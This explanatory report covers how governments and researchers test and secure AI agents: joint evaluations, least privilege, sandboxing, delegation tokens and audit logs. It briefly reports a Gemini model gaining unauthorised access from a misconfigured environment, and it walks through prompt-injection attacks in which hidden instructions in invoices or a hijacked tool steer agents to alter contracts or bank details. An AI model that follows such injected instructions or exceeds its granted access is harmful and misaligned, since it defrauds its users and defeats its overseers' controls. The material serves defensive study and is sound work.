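The joint testing exercise aimed to find out how to test agents, more than to rank models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that in earlier rounds, small changes in method had greatly affected results. If two institutes get different results from what they believe is the same test, a shared rule that depends on passing it will mean different things in different countries.

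Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes assembled 156 tasks and translated them from English into eight other languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools in place of real services such as email.

In some tasks the user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others combined a harmless request with a prompt injection hidden in a file, and the agent had to do the job while ignoring the injection. The leak tests also included harmless requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

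The institutes tested two models, which they did not name. Model A, the larger, passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, and averaged about 46%. Model B, a smaller model that anyone can download, averaged about 23%. In the previous joint test, which used conversations, pass rates had reached about 99%, and even the weakest category had scored higher than any agent did in this test.

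These figures overstate how often the agents did harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed during execution. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. The two exercises also used different models and tasks, so Seah and colleagues treat the comparison as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, not as a measurement of the gap. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

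A result from the Canadian team shows that a pass rate can be misleading. When a harmless task contained an injected instruction, the agents were safer in Farsi than in English. The researchers examined what the agents had done and concluded that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, including the attacker's. The researchers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

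The institutes also tested whether AI models could judge agent runs by having two other models assess the same runs as human annotators from the participating countries. On average, one disagreed with the humans about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages the models were more lenient. In one case, an agent received a request to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judging models classified the request as harmless.

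The human annotators did not always agree either. They differed over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Every institute presumably accepted that agents should not leak sensitive information, and they disagreed only when they had to apply that principle to a particular email.

UK AISI led the other strand, which tested hacking skills. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two openly available models a set of security puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They then varied the settings, including the prompts, the tools and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Teams from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU AI Office read the transcripts.

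Doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment mattered more. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

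Dividing the work among so many teams also left an inconsistency in the report. According to its main findings, Model F became less accurate at higher temperatures and Model E was largely unaffected. In the detailed results, however, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose. The two passages may rely on different runs, or one team may have swapped the labels. The contradiction remained after nine institutes reviewed the report, so having many names on a document does not guarantee that anyone checked every line.

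### From safety to measurement

In June 2025, shortly before the results came out, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* that the new name marked a shift from reducing long-term risk towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

The network followed in December, when its members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (hereafter the Network). The UK became its coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to the group's long-term priorities and the pace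 of AI development. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, American influence.

The Network's 2024 mission statement covered both risks and mitigations, so a list of protective measures for agents would have fitted it well. The Network now describes its work as strengthening the science behind evaluations. It is therefore more likely to agree on how to test a kill switch than to recommend that every agent have one.

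### From a US draft to an international text

In February 2026 the Network published the points on which its members agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, and consider how a system performs in different languages. Two of the points match lessons from the joint tests: evaluators should check transcripts for faults, and they should not assume that safeguards work equally well in every language.

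The same statement lists five open questions, including what evaluators should keep secret and how they should test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it. The second question matters most for agents, since an agent's tools and permissions largely determine what harm it can do. Publishing disagreements alongside agreements makes the statement more informative than one that lists only agreements.

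On 13 February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published its own account of the statement, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It said that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The UK's version describes the same consensus as a matter of shared science. Governments that want a text for different reasons can still agree on it if the text doesn't state those reasons.

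One of those American efforts was NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a standard set of tasks and scores the results. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. CAISI based the draft on measurement research and its experience testing models with leading US AI organisations.

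Anyone could comment on the draft. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a main objective of evaluations, because a system can be accurate on average and still behave unpredictably. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a group of civil rights and civil society organisations, welcomed the framework and asked NIST to expand it. NIST does not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders will struggle to tell which ones changed the text.

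In July, at a meeting in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2 and adds advice for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not make). The document links to the January draft of NIST AI 800-2, so the international text is based on a national one that was still open to change when NIST published it.

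The Network also refers readers to other members' work, including Singapore's guide to testing AI applications, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a joint British and American paper on reading test logs. UK AISI supplied a method for dividing up test questions. With a benchmark of 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to get a first sense of how the model behaves, 150 to find the prompts and settings that produce its best performance, and the remaining 46 for the final score. Tuning the prompts on the questions used for the final score would make the model look better than it is.

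The document also addresses problems that the joint test exposed. It recommends that evaluators who use an AI model for marking compare a sample of its judgements with human ones, start with small runs to catch faults, and disable internet access where a test does not need it. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer showed what can happen when a test environment is less isolated than its operators believe.

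But the Network put evaluations of agents outside the document's scope. It notes that many of the same practices apply to agents and refers readers elsewhere for the rest, including back to NIST AI 800-2. The document also excludes tests with deliberate attacks and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it largely covers measuring what a model can do.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that individual members of the Network wrote about three of February's open questions under their own names, rather than jointly. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about sharing information, and France's about priorities for evaluators with limited resources. This lets work continue without committing the other members, and a later joint text could adopt whatever the members come to accept.

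After Seoul, the members said they would agree on further practices, with particular attention to agents. No Network text on agents appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Whether agreement is evidence

If American, Chinese, Singaporean and European bodies all recommend least privilege and audit logs, their agreement may be evidence that those measures work. The strength of that evidence depends on how the bodies reached agreement.

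Suppose that each security body recommends 90% of the measures that work and 50% of those that do not. A single recommendation then multiplies the odds that a measure works by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. Five independent recommendations multiply the odds by 1.8⁵, or about 19. But if four of the bodies copied the first, all five together multiply the odds by only 1.8.

The texts are only partly independent of each other. Both the six-agency guidance and the Singapore report drew on OWASP's list, and the Singapore report also drew on the six-agency guidance. At least four people, three of them from IMDA, contributed to both the Singapore report and the Network's joint test of agents. The Network's July document relies on a NIST draft that reflects work with American companies. The Chinese and Five Eyes texts may be more independent of each other, since the agencies' reading list contains no Chinese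 source, but both could still have drawn on the same research papers.

The way Bengio and colleagues gathered their evidence also favours finding agreement. One of their stated goals was to show where different frameworks align, and they illustrate each principle with bodies and companies that follow it. They do not count the companies that don't, so their method can show that a practice exists in several places but not how common it is. They acknowledge that frameworks agree less on agents than on more established areas of AI risk.

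Much of the evidence on company practice comes from the companies themselves. For least privilege, it includes OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Anthropic's account of its own sandbox, and a submission to the US government in which Amazon's cloud business presents its own access-control product. Staff from several companies whose practices appear in the report, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei, also contributed to it. Such sources are useful for learning what a control is supposed to do, but they are much weaker evidence that it withstands attack or reduces harm.

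Some of the agreement also comes from general wording. If a principle is so broad that a body would endorse it whether or not it worked, the factor in the calculation above falls to 1, and further endorsements add no evidence that it works. Human oversight is an example, since hardly anyone would publish a list that opposed it. The matches between texts can also be loose. Bengio and colleagues cite Article 13 of the EU's AI Act in support of traceable identity, but the passages they quote are about telling deployers what a high-risk system can do and helping them interpret its output, and do not require an agent to carry an identifier.

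Agreement is more convincing when it is specific and requires the parties to give something up. If a Chinese and an American company both switched off their agents' internet access by default, and lost customers as a result, that would be stronger evidence of agreement than a dozen documents in favour of restricting access.

Shared wording can be useful even when it proves little. A company that sells an invoice agent in Singapore, Australia and the UK would rather build one audit log than three. If all three countries ask for a unique identity for each agent and a record of its tool calls, the company can design both once and give every customer the same documentation. The measures do not have to be the best possible for this to help, just as a standard paper size is useful although no size is ideal. Bengio and colleagues list compliance across countries as one purpose of comparing the frameworks,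 along with mutual recognition, where one country accepts another's checks.

The benefit shrinks when countries use the same words for different requirements. An Australian customer that follows the six-agency guidance literally would not let the agent draft payments, while a customer in Singapore could, with a clerk's approval, so the company would still need two configurations. Mutual recognition is further off because the voluntary texts set up no official check of an agent that another country could accept. Common wording also spreads mistakes. If the shared log format leaves out something that investigators need, it will be missing in all three countries.

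## Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. It limits the damage from mistakes, attacks and badly chosen goals, though it does little to prevent them. Isolation also limits damage, by running the agent's software in a sandbox that restricts which files and networks it can reach at all. This differs from a permission check, which controls the requests an agent makes through its tools.

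### Why permissions set at installation suit agents badly

Most software gets its permissions when someone installs it. This works well for a payroll program, which needs the same staff list and bank connection every month. An agent's needs depend on what people ask it to do. An invoice agent might match an invoice to a purchase order on Monday, then need to edit supplier records on Tuesday because a clerk asks it why a supplier appears twice in the database. A company that sets permissions once has to grant everything the agent might ever need, so the agent can edit supplier records even while it is reading a stranger's invoice.

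If an agent has 20 tools and a typical task uses 3, anyone who hijacks the agent during that task can also use the other 17. Unneeded permissions also tend to accumulate, because people add a permission when a task fails without it but don't remove unnecessary ones that cause no visible trouble. The six-agency guidance warns of this "scope creep" and gives two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

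### One request under task-scoped access

The alternative is to grant access for each task and withdraw it afterwards. For the €8,400 valve invoice, this could work as follows.

1. The invoice arrives, and ordinary software opens a task of the type "settle one invoice". The company has decided in advance what this type of task needs: the supplier's record, contract, orders and deliveries to read, and one payment to draft.
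2. An access service issues the agent a short-lived credential for this task. It covers one supplier and one payment of up to €8,400 to the bank account on file, and it expires after fifteen minutes.
3. The agent makes its tool calls, and a policy service outside the model checks each one against the credential. It allows the request for the purchase order. If small print in the invoice persuades the agent to change the supplier's bank details, the policy service refuses, because nothing in the credential permits it.
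4. The agent drafts the payment, and the credential expires. If the agent tries to read the contract again an hour later, it gets an error.

The six agencies recommend most of these elements. They advise organisations to limit an agent's access to the exact resources, operations and times it needs, to use credentials that expire when the job is complete, and to check every request at a central decision point. If the agent needs extra rights for part of a task, it should lose them as soon as that part is finished.

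The first step is the easiest to get wrong. If the model reads the invoice before requesting access, a fraudster can write the invoice so that the model requests too much. The task type should therefore come from something the fraudster does not control, such as the clerk's request or a fixed rule for the accounts mailbox.

The checks need not slow the agent down. Tallam built the core of a policy engine for agents and measured decision times under ten microseconds, whereas a model commonly takes seconds to produce its next step. Most of the burden comes from writing the task types and from the legitimate work they block.

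### The confused deputy with broad and narrow access

In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker takes over one of an agent's minor tools and so gains the agent's broad access. The agencies do not name the tool, but it could be a currency converter, for example. The company had granted the access to reduce friction and reviewed it only when it first deployed the agent.

The attacker has no account in the contract system, which would refuse any request from the currency converter. But the agent reads whatever the converter returns, so the attacker makes the converter return an exchange rate followed by an instruction to raise the price in a supplier's contract. If the agent follows the instruction, it becomes a confused deputy, and the contract system carries out the request because it comes from a trusted agent with the right permission.

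Suppose the company has 200 suppliers and six operations matter most. The table shows how narrowing permissions changes the number of suppliers the attacker can affect through the agent during one task.

| Operation | Broad access | Task-scoped access |
|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's record | 200 | 1 |
| Edit a supplier's record | 200 | 0 |
| Read a contract | 200 | 1 |
| Edit a contract | 200 | 0 |
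| Draft a payment | 200 | 1 |
| Approve a payment | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 3 |

The drop from 1,200 to 3 overstates the protection because it covers only a single task. An attacker who keeps control of the converter for two months may see the agent handle every supplier in turn, and can then use the three permitted operations on all 200, for a total of 600, half the original number. Short-lived access only slows this attacker down. The lasting protection comes from the operations the agent is never permitted to perform, which include both of the attacker's actions in the agencies' scenario, altering contracts and approving payments.

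The attacker can still cause some harm. A false draft can send money only to an account already on file, and only if the clerk releases it. Leaked prices are a bigger worry, because the agent can read contracts and the attacker could tell it to include their contents in its next request to the converter. The company can mostly prevent this by limiting each request to one number and two currency codes.

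A second defence is to compare the agent's authority with that of the person asking. If the system allowed only actions that both could perform, the insider who asked the update agent to clean up the firewall logs would be refused. Tallam applies this rule to whole chains, so an agent can use only the authority that every person and agent above it also holds. The rule depends on a reliable record of who asked whom.

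### How harmless permissions add up

One way to stop the invoice agent from emailing one supplier's confidential prices to another is to split the work so that no single agent can both read price agreements and email suppliers.

Suppose the company now has three agents. The invoice agent reads the price agreements and writes case notes in a shared folder. A reporting agent reads the notes and writes a weekly summary on each supplier. A mail agent reads the summaries and writes to suppliers about late deliveries. Someone who reviews the six permissions one at a time will find nothing wrong.

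Drawn as a graph, with an arrow wherever information can pass, the permissions look like this:

price agreements → invoice agent → case notes → reporting agent → summaries → mail agent → suppliers

A reviewer can check the arrangement by starting at the price agreements and marking everything one arrow away, then everything one arrow from there, until nothing new appears. If the suppliers end up marked, a confidential price could reach them. No agent has permission to send price agreements to suppliers, but the three together can get a price to them if the invoice agent puts it in its notes to explain a discrepancy and the other two pass it along.

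Removing any one arrow breaks this path, but the company could also keep all six and restrict what passes along one of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents interact, recommends fixed formats for anything agents pass to each other, so that software can validate it. A case note with fields for the supplier's name, the invoice number and the type of dispute leaves little room for a price. The framework also recommends that organisations ensure their agents cannot cause serious harm with the actions available to them *collectively*, which is stricter than checking each agent separately.

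Rules about delegation do not help here, because nobody has delegated anything and the three agents only share folders. Tallam also proposes that an agent that has read confidential material should lose the right to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session. That would stop a single agent from leaking the prices, but in the chain of three, the restriction would have to follow the information from one agent to the next.

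Later changes can also make the review outdated. If the company removes the reporting agent's access to the notes but six months later adds a fourth agent that reads them and answers supplier queries, the new agent reopens the path. Its two permissions look as harmless as the others did, so the company has to check the whole graph whenever it changes a permission.

### Least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) turns this kind of check into a design rule called least autonomy. It extends least privilege, which covers what an agent can access, to include what the agent could cause through other agents it can influence.

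The theory begins with a measure of how far apart two resources are in an organisation. Parisel arranges the resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top (depth 0), large divisions below it, then departments, then teams. For two different resources, the distance is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. With F at 1.75, two resources in different finance teams are about 0.055 apart. A finance resource and an engineering resource, which share only a division, are about 0.219 apart. Two resources with nothing in common but the company are 0.875 apart. Each step up the tree multiplies the distance by four, so sensitivity can never outweigh position in the tree.

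Parisel then draws a graph of agents, with an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The first agent must be able to write something that the second reads, or the two must be able to message each other directly. The distance between the resources they can use must also reach a threshold that the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

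A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans a greater distance than a set budget.
- Someone has explicitly authorised every arrow.
- No harmful combination exists. An agent must not be able to influence another agent whose access it approves, or influence the agent that approves its own access. No path may connect areas that company policy keeps apart, such as production systems and financial controls.

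In Parisel's worked example, the threshold is 0.21875, the distance between Finance and Engineering, and the budget is 0.5. One agent can write audit evidence and read legal holds, which are 0.875 apart, so it breaks the first condition without interacting with another agent. In another case, one agent requests the release of restricted data and another decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent can also write to the evidence queue that the deciding agent reads, so it can influence the decision about its own access.

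That second case shows a difficulty with the theory, because people who apply for something normally supply the evidence. The arrangement is riskier with agents, since the deciding agent may treat a sentence in the evidence as an instruction. But a rule that flags the arrangement will also flag many ordinary approval processes. Parisel calls the model conservative because an arrow means that influence is possible, not that any information has passed.

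The model can also leave out risky interactions. Suppose one finance agent edits suppliers' bank details and another reads them to draft payments. This is the classic route for invoice fraud, but the graph has no arrow between the two agents because resources within Finance are at most 0.0625 apart, well below the example's threshold. Parisel leaves such close-range interactions to ordinary least privilege. A company could include them by lowering the threshold, and a threshold of zero would include every interaction, but its staff would then have more arrows to review.

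The method takes little computation. With 50 agents and 20 permitted actions each, a program has to compare at most 980,000 pairs of actions. Most of the work is in the labels, because someone has to decide how sensitive each resource is, which areas must stay apart and what each approval permits, and then keep all of this up to date. Parisel's evidence is a constructed example, so it remains unclear how many real problems the method would find in a working company, or how many false alarms it would raise.

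### Sandboxes

When a tool can run programs, permission checks do not cover what those programs do. A coding agent may make one tool call, "run this script", and the script may then open a thousand files, but the policy service checks only the call. A sandbox restricts the script too, because the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) enforces the sandbox's limits on every program the agent starts, including programs the agent has written itself.

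File isolation gives the agent a working folder and hides everything else or makes it read-only. Network isolation sends the agent's outgoing connections through a gateway outside the sandbox, which passes only those to approved addresses. Either is weak without the other:

- If the files are isolated but the network is open, a hijacked agent can still send out everything in its working folder. That folder has to contain real material or the agent could not work.
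- If the network is isolated but the files are open, the agent can change a script that some other program runs outside the sandbox. That program has a network connection, and it will send the data on the agent's behalf.

Anthropic made the same argument in 2025 when it added both kinds of isolation to its coding agent. Even with both, data can leave through an approved address if anyone can post material there, as on many code-sharing sites, so a short list of approved addresses is not necessarily safe.

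Passwords need separate treatment because an agent that holds one can use it wherever the agent can connect. The gateway can instead hold the password and add it to approved requests after they leave the sandbox, so the agent never sees it. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), a study of security in the open-source agent system OpenClaw, found that practitioners give similar advice. They recommend separate credentials for each service, no real credentials in experiments, and no secrets in prompts, logs, files or tool outputs. They also suggest virtual machines and read-only folders, and consider containment necessary in practice because agents' behaviour is hard to predict.

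A sandbox is only as secure as its configuration. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) compares the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic with one involving Google's Gemini, which reportedly got a live connection from a misconfigured environment and stopped after gaining unauthorised access. The paper concludes that nobody can infer safety from the model or the sandbox alone, and calls for containment that is independent of both. One easy precaution is to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run. This would probably have exposed the open connection that Anthropic and its contractor believed was closed.

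In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues called for models capable of hacking to be cut off from the internet by default, as Kervin (2026) reported in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*. Under this default, someone has to open a connection deliberately, so a misunderstanding between two companies is less likely to leave one open. The default would not have prevented the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where staff had opened the connection on purpose.

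### Canada's containment guidance

Canada's national AI safety institute has published guidance on containing agents, written by researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. The guidance recommends ways for organisations to restrict an agent's access and limit the damage if something goes wrong (Kervin, *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, 4 December 2026). These two aims correspond closely to least privilege and isolation.

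The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes the guidance as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. The playbook resembles the UK cyber centre's August advice more than it resembles the six-agency guidance, which Canada's cyber centre co-wrote. A Canadian company therefore has advice from two federal bodies. It could follow both by using agents only for low-risk tasks by default, as the six agencies advise, and using the playbook to contain the agents it deploys.

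The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute belongs to the Network, but this guidance is a national text. The institute describes its role as research, joint testing and guidance for developers, users and the public, so its recommendations are advisory. They may still matter internationally, because the Network has already based one joint text on a national draft.

### What the controls achieve in tests

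Much of the published measurement uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. Debenedetti and colleagues released it in 2024 with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases that combine a task with a prompt injection. They tested a simple form of least privilege. The model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside material, and the software then blocks the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from more than half to less than a tenth, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

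Restricting an agent's tools cannot stop an attack that needs only the tools the task requires, as in 17% of the test cases. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill needs the payment tool, which is also all a fraudster needs. Limits on the recipient and the amount, as in the valve credential, stop some of these attacks.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tested a stricter system called CaMeL. As Tallam explains, CaMeL bases its plan only on the user's trusted request, so text in an email or a web page cannot alter the plan. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that origin before each tool call. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent completed 77% of tasks with these protections and 84% without them.

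An office might accept that loss for payments but not for drafting meeting notes. Both experiments used models that are old by late 2026, so the completion rates are probably out of date. The protection should change less with newer models, because it comes from ordinary software that blocks an action even when the model has been fooled.

Sandboxing can also make an agent more convenient. Without a sandbox, a cautious coding agent asks its user before almost every command. Inside one, it can run harmless commands freely and ask only when it needs to go outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, but it suggests that a well-placed boundary can replace many small decisions that people were likely to make carelessly.

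### Can anyone know in advance what an agent needs?

The most serious objection to least privilege is that people use agents for tasks whose steps they cannot all specify in advance. Suppose the valve delivery came in two parts, the second under the name of a company the supplier had recently bought. To settle the invoice, the agent needs a record that its credential does not cover, and nobody could have known this before the agent found the first delivery note. AgentDojo's tool filter has the same weakness, since it fails when the result of one step determines which tools the next step needs.

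One reply is that most tasks are more predictable than this. A company that has processed ten thousand invoices can check which records each one required and define a task type that covers, say, 95% of them. For the remaining 5%, the agent stops and asks for more access, which a person or a stricter rule can grant for that case. This works as long as such requests are rare, but if the task type covers only half the invoices, staff will spend much of their time approving exceptions.

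A company can also restrict some kinds of access more than others. It is often hard to predict which records an agent will need to read, but much easier to predict that it will never need to edit a contract. The company could therefore let the invoice agent read any delivery record but restrict what it can change. Broad read access increases the risk of leaks, so the company should also limit where the agent can send information. For example, if an agent can read everything in the purchasing department, the company should restrict whom it can email.

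Meta proposed a rule of this kind in 2025, called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy material, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. The rule can be applied without predicting an agent's individual steps, and it covers the invoice agent, which has all three properties. But it is crude, because an agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete files satisfies the rule if it has no private data, and could still do a lot of damage.

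Even these broad limits are too tight for some work. An agent investigating an unexplained fall in profits, for example, might need almost any file in the company. The company can isolate such an agent instead of restricting which files it reads. It can copy the files into a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, let the agent read and change the copies freely, and have a person review the results before anything leaves the sandbox. This suits analysis but not tasks such as making payments, which require the agent to act on live systems.

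The remaining option is to choose tasks whose needs are predictable. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises that in many federal settings agents work best in tightly scoped internal workflows with limited permissions, and that public servants should make the final decisions. An organisation that follows this advice gives up some open-ended work, where agents have their greatest advantage over ordinary software.

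## Agent identity and audit records

Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do, but they will not prevent all of it. When harm occurs, an audit has to establish which agent did what, for whom, and with whose authority. As Tallam notes, Saltzer and Schroeder recognised in 1975 that a system that cannot prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably.

### Why a borrowed login defeats an audit

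The easiest way to connect an agent to a company's software is to let it use an employee's login. Suppose a clerk lends hers to an agent that handles invoices, and €8,400 goes to a fraudster's account. The bank's log lists the clerk as the person who drafted the payment. She may have typed it herself, the agent may have drafted it at her request, or an instruction in an invoice's small print may have led the agent to draft it while she was at lunch. The log entry looks the same in each case. If she has lent the login to a second agent too, nobody can tell from the log which one to switch off, and changing her password locks out both agents and the clerk.

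If all the company's agents share one key instead, the log shows that an agent acted but not which one, or for whom. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, concludes that both practices destroy the accountability that made OAuth valuable. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, lets people give an application limited access without sharing their password. Outside services have even less information about who acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, notes that agents often impersonate their users by operating a web browser, and the website cannot detect this.

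Both documents favour "on behalf of" delegation, in which the agent presents a token (a small piece of data that proves what its holder may do) that names the person and the agent separately.

### From a clerk's grant to a sub-agent's credential

For the valve invoice, delegation could work like this.

1. The clerk signs in to the company's authorisation server and asks the agent to settle the invoice. The server issues a token that identifies her.
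2. The agent sends that token back to the server along with its own credential, which no other agent holds.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token. A field called "sub" (subject) contains the clerk's identity, and a field called "act" (actor) contains the agent's. The token covers this one invoice and expires after fifteen minutes.
4. The agent presents the new token to the order database, which checks it and logs both names.
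5. The agent passes the delivery check to a sub-agent, so the server issues a third token. This one permits only reading the supplier's delivery records and expires after two minutes. The clerk is still the subject, the sub-agent is now the actor, and the invoice agent's name sits inside the actor field as the previous link.
6. The sub-agent reads the delivery record, and the delivery system logs the whole chain.

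*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between two functions of these tokens. Identity binding establishes who acts for whom, and delegation limits the authority passed on. Existing standards handle identity binding better than delegation. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), the standard for exchanging tokens can record a chain of actors, but it does not require the infrastructure to calculate a narrower scope at each link, so the company itself has to add the narrowing in step 5.

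Tallam's rule about shared authority can limit a task to the unexpired permissions that all participants hold. Suppose the clerk can read orders and deliveries, and draft and release payments. The invoice agent can read orders and deliveries, draft payments and email suppliers, and the sub-agent can read and edit deliveries. All three share only the permission to read deliveries, so the sub-agent cannot edit a delivery record on this task, even though it can on others.

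The standards also leave gaps in the record. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires a token to identify whoever most recently delegated authority. It recommends stating the purpose of the delegation, but makes the full delegation chain optional. A company could therefore follow the proposal and still be unable to trace a sub-agent's action to the clerk. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it.

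*AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, proposes that agents build on existing login standards and that the audit trail include the user's identity. The draft can still change, and companies do not have to follow it.

*AI Identity* describes a method for when the clerk is away and the agent needs her authority. The agent sends its request directly to the company's identity service, which shows a prompt on a device she registered earlier. If she approves, the service issues the token. Because the prompt does not pass through the agent, a hijacked agent cannot reword it.

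### Signed requests to outsiders

A supplier's website has no reason to trust tokens from the clerk's company, but an agent can sign its web requests. The organisation running the agent creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Its software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the address and the time. The website checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered those parts or signed with a different key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its web requests this way, and Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, checks such signatures.

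The signature establishes whose software sent the request, but not who asked for it or whether that person had the authority to. Payment schemes also address authorisation. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which turns a user's authorisation into a signed mandate. The mandate includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the transaction's contents, which no longer matches if an agent changes the payee. A thief might still present the same mandate twice, so other researchers have added a rule that each mandate works only once.

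*Provable Authority* also deals with spending limits that several agents share. Suppose a company lets its agents spend €10,000 a day in total, and two agents each request €6,000 at the same time. If both check the limit before either payment counts against it, both payments go through. The proposed protocol reserves the money as part of the check, so only €4,000 is left when the second agent checks.

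### Agents that exist for seconds

At the end of the month, the invoice agent might start forty delivery checkers that each run for eight seconds. Registering each one by hand would take longer than the work itself, and giving each one a long-lived key would leave forty unused keys that someone could steal. But if all forty share a key, an auditor can't tell from the log which checker took which action.

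The platform that launches the agents can instead give each one a credential as it starts. It contains a unique instance number and the identity of the agent that requested the launch, and it expires when the task ends. Google Cloud also ties an agent's credentials to the environment in which it runs, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. The log also needs an entry for every launch, because the instance will no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. A central register like the one China plans is better suited to agent products than to such short-lived instances.

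Some agents remain active after the session in which someone authorised them ends. If a clerk leaves the company, a rule has to specify whether her agent's credentials lapse, pass to her successor or need a new approval.

### What a log entry should contain

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but a log is useful to an investigator only if it has the right fields. An entry for the valve payment could look like this.

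| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and position | 14:03:07, entry 3 |
| Agent | Invoice agent, instance 5127, with its software and model versions |
| Authority | Clerk 26, then the invoice agent; credential number and expiry time |
| Material read | Invoice email, purchase order 1182, delivery record 507 |
| Tool call | Draft a payment of €8,400 to the account ending 2716 |
| Permission check | Allowed under the rule for settling one invoice |
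| Result | Draft created, with the bank's reference number |

A record of what an agent read matters most after a prompt injection. In the procurement scenario from the six-agency guidance, an investigator could use this record to see what the agent read just before it altered a contract, and so trace the change to the compromised tool. The guidance therefore recommends recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

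The agencies warn that an agent may act differently even when the prompts appear identical, partly because models generate text with some randomness. Investigators therefore cannot rely on running the agent again to recover details missing from its log.

The log should also include refused requests. If an agent tries to edit bank details five times in one morning and the policy service refuses each time, the agent has probably read hostile instructions, even though no money has moved. The agencies also recommend logging changes to agents' identities and privileges, which would show, for example, that someone gave the agent an extra permission the day before a theft.

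### How a hash chain exposes an edited entry

Someone with access to the log could edit it afterwards, and a hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. The same data always gives the same number, and with a good function nobody can find other data that gives it too. In a chain, each hash covers both the current entry and the previous hash:

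h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

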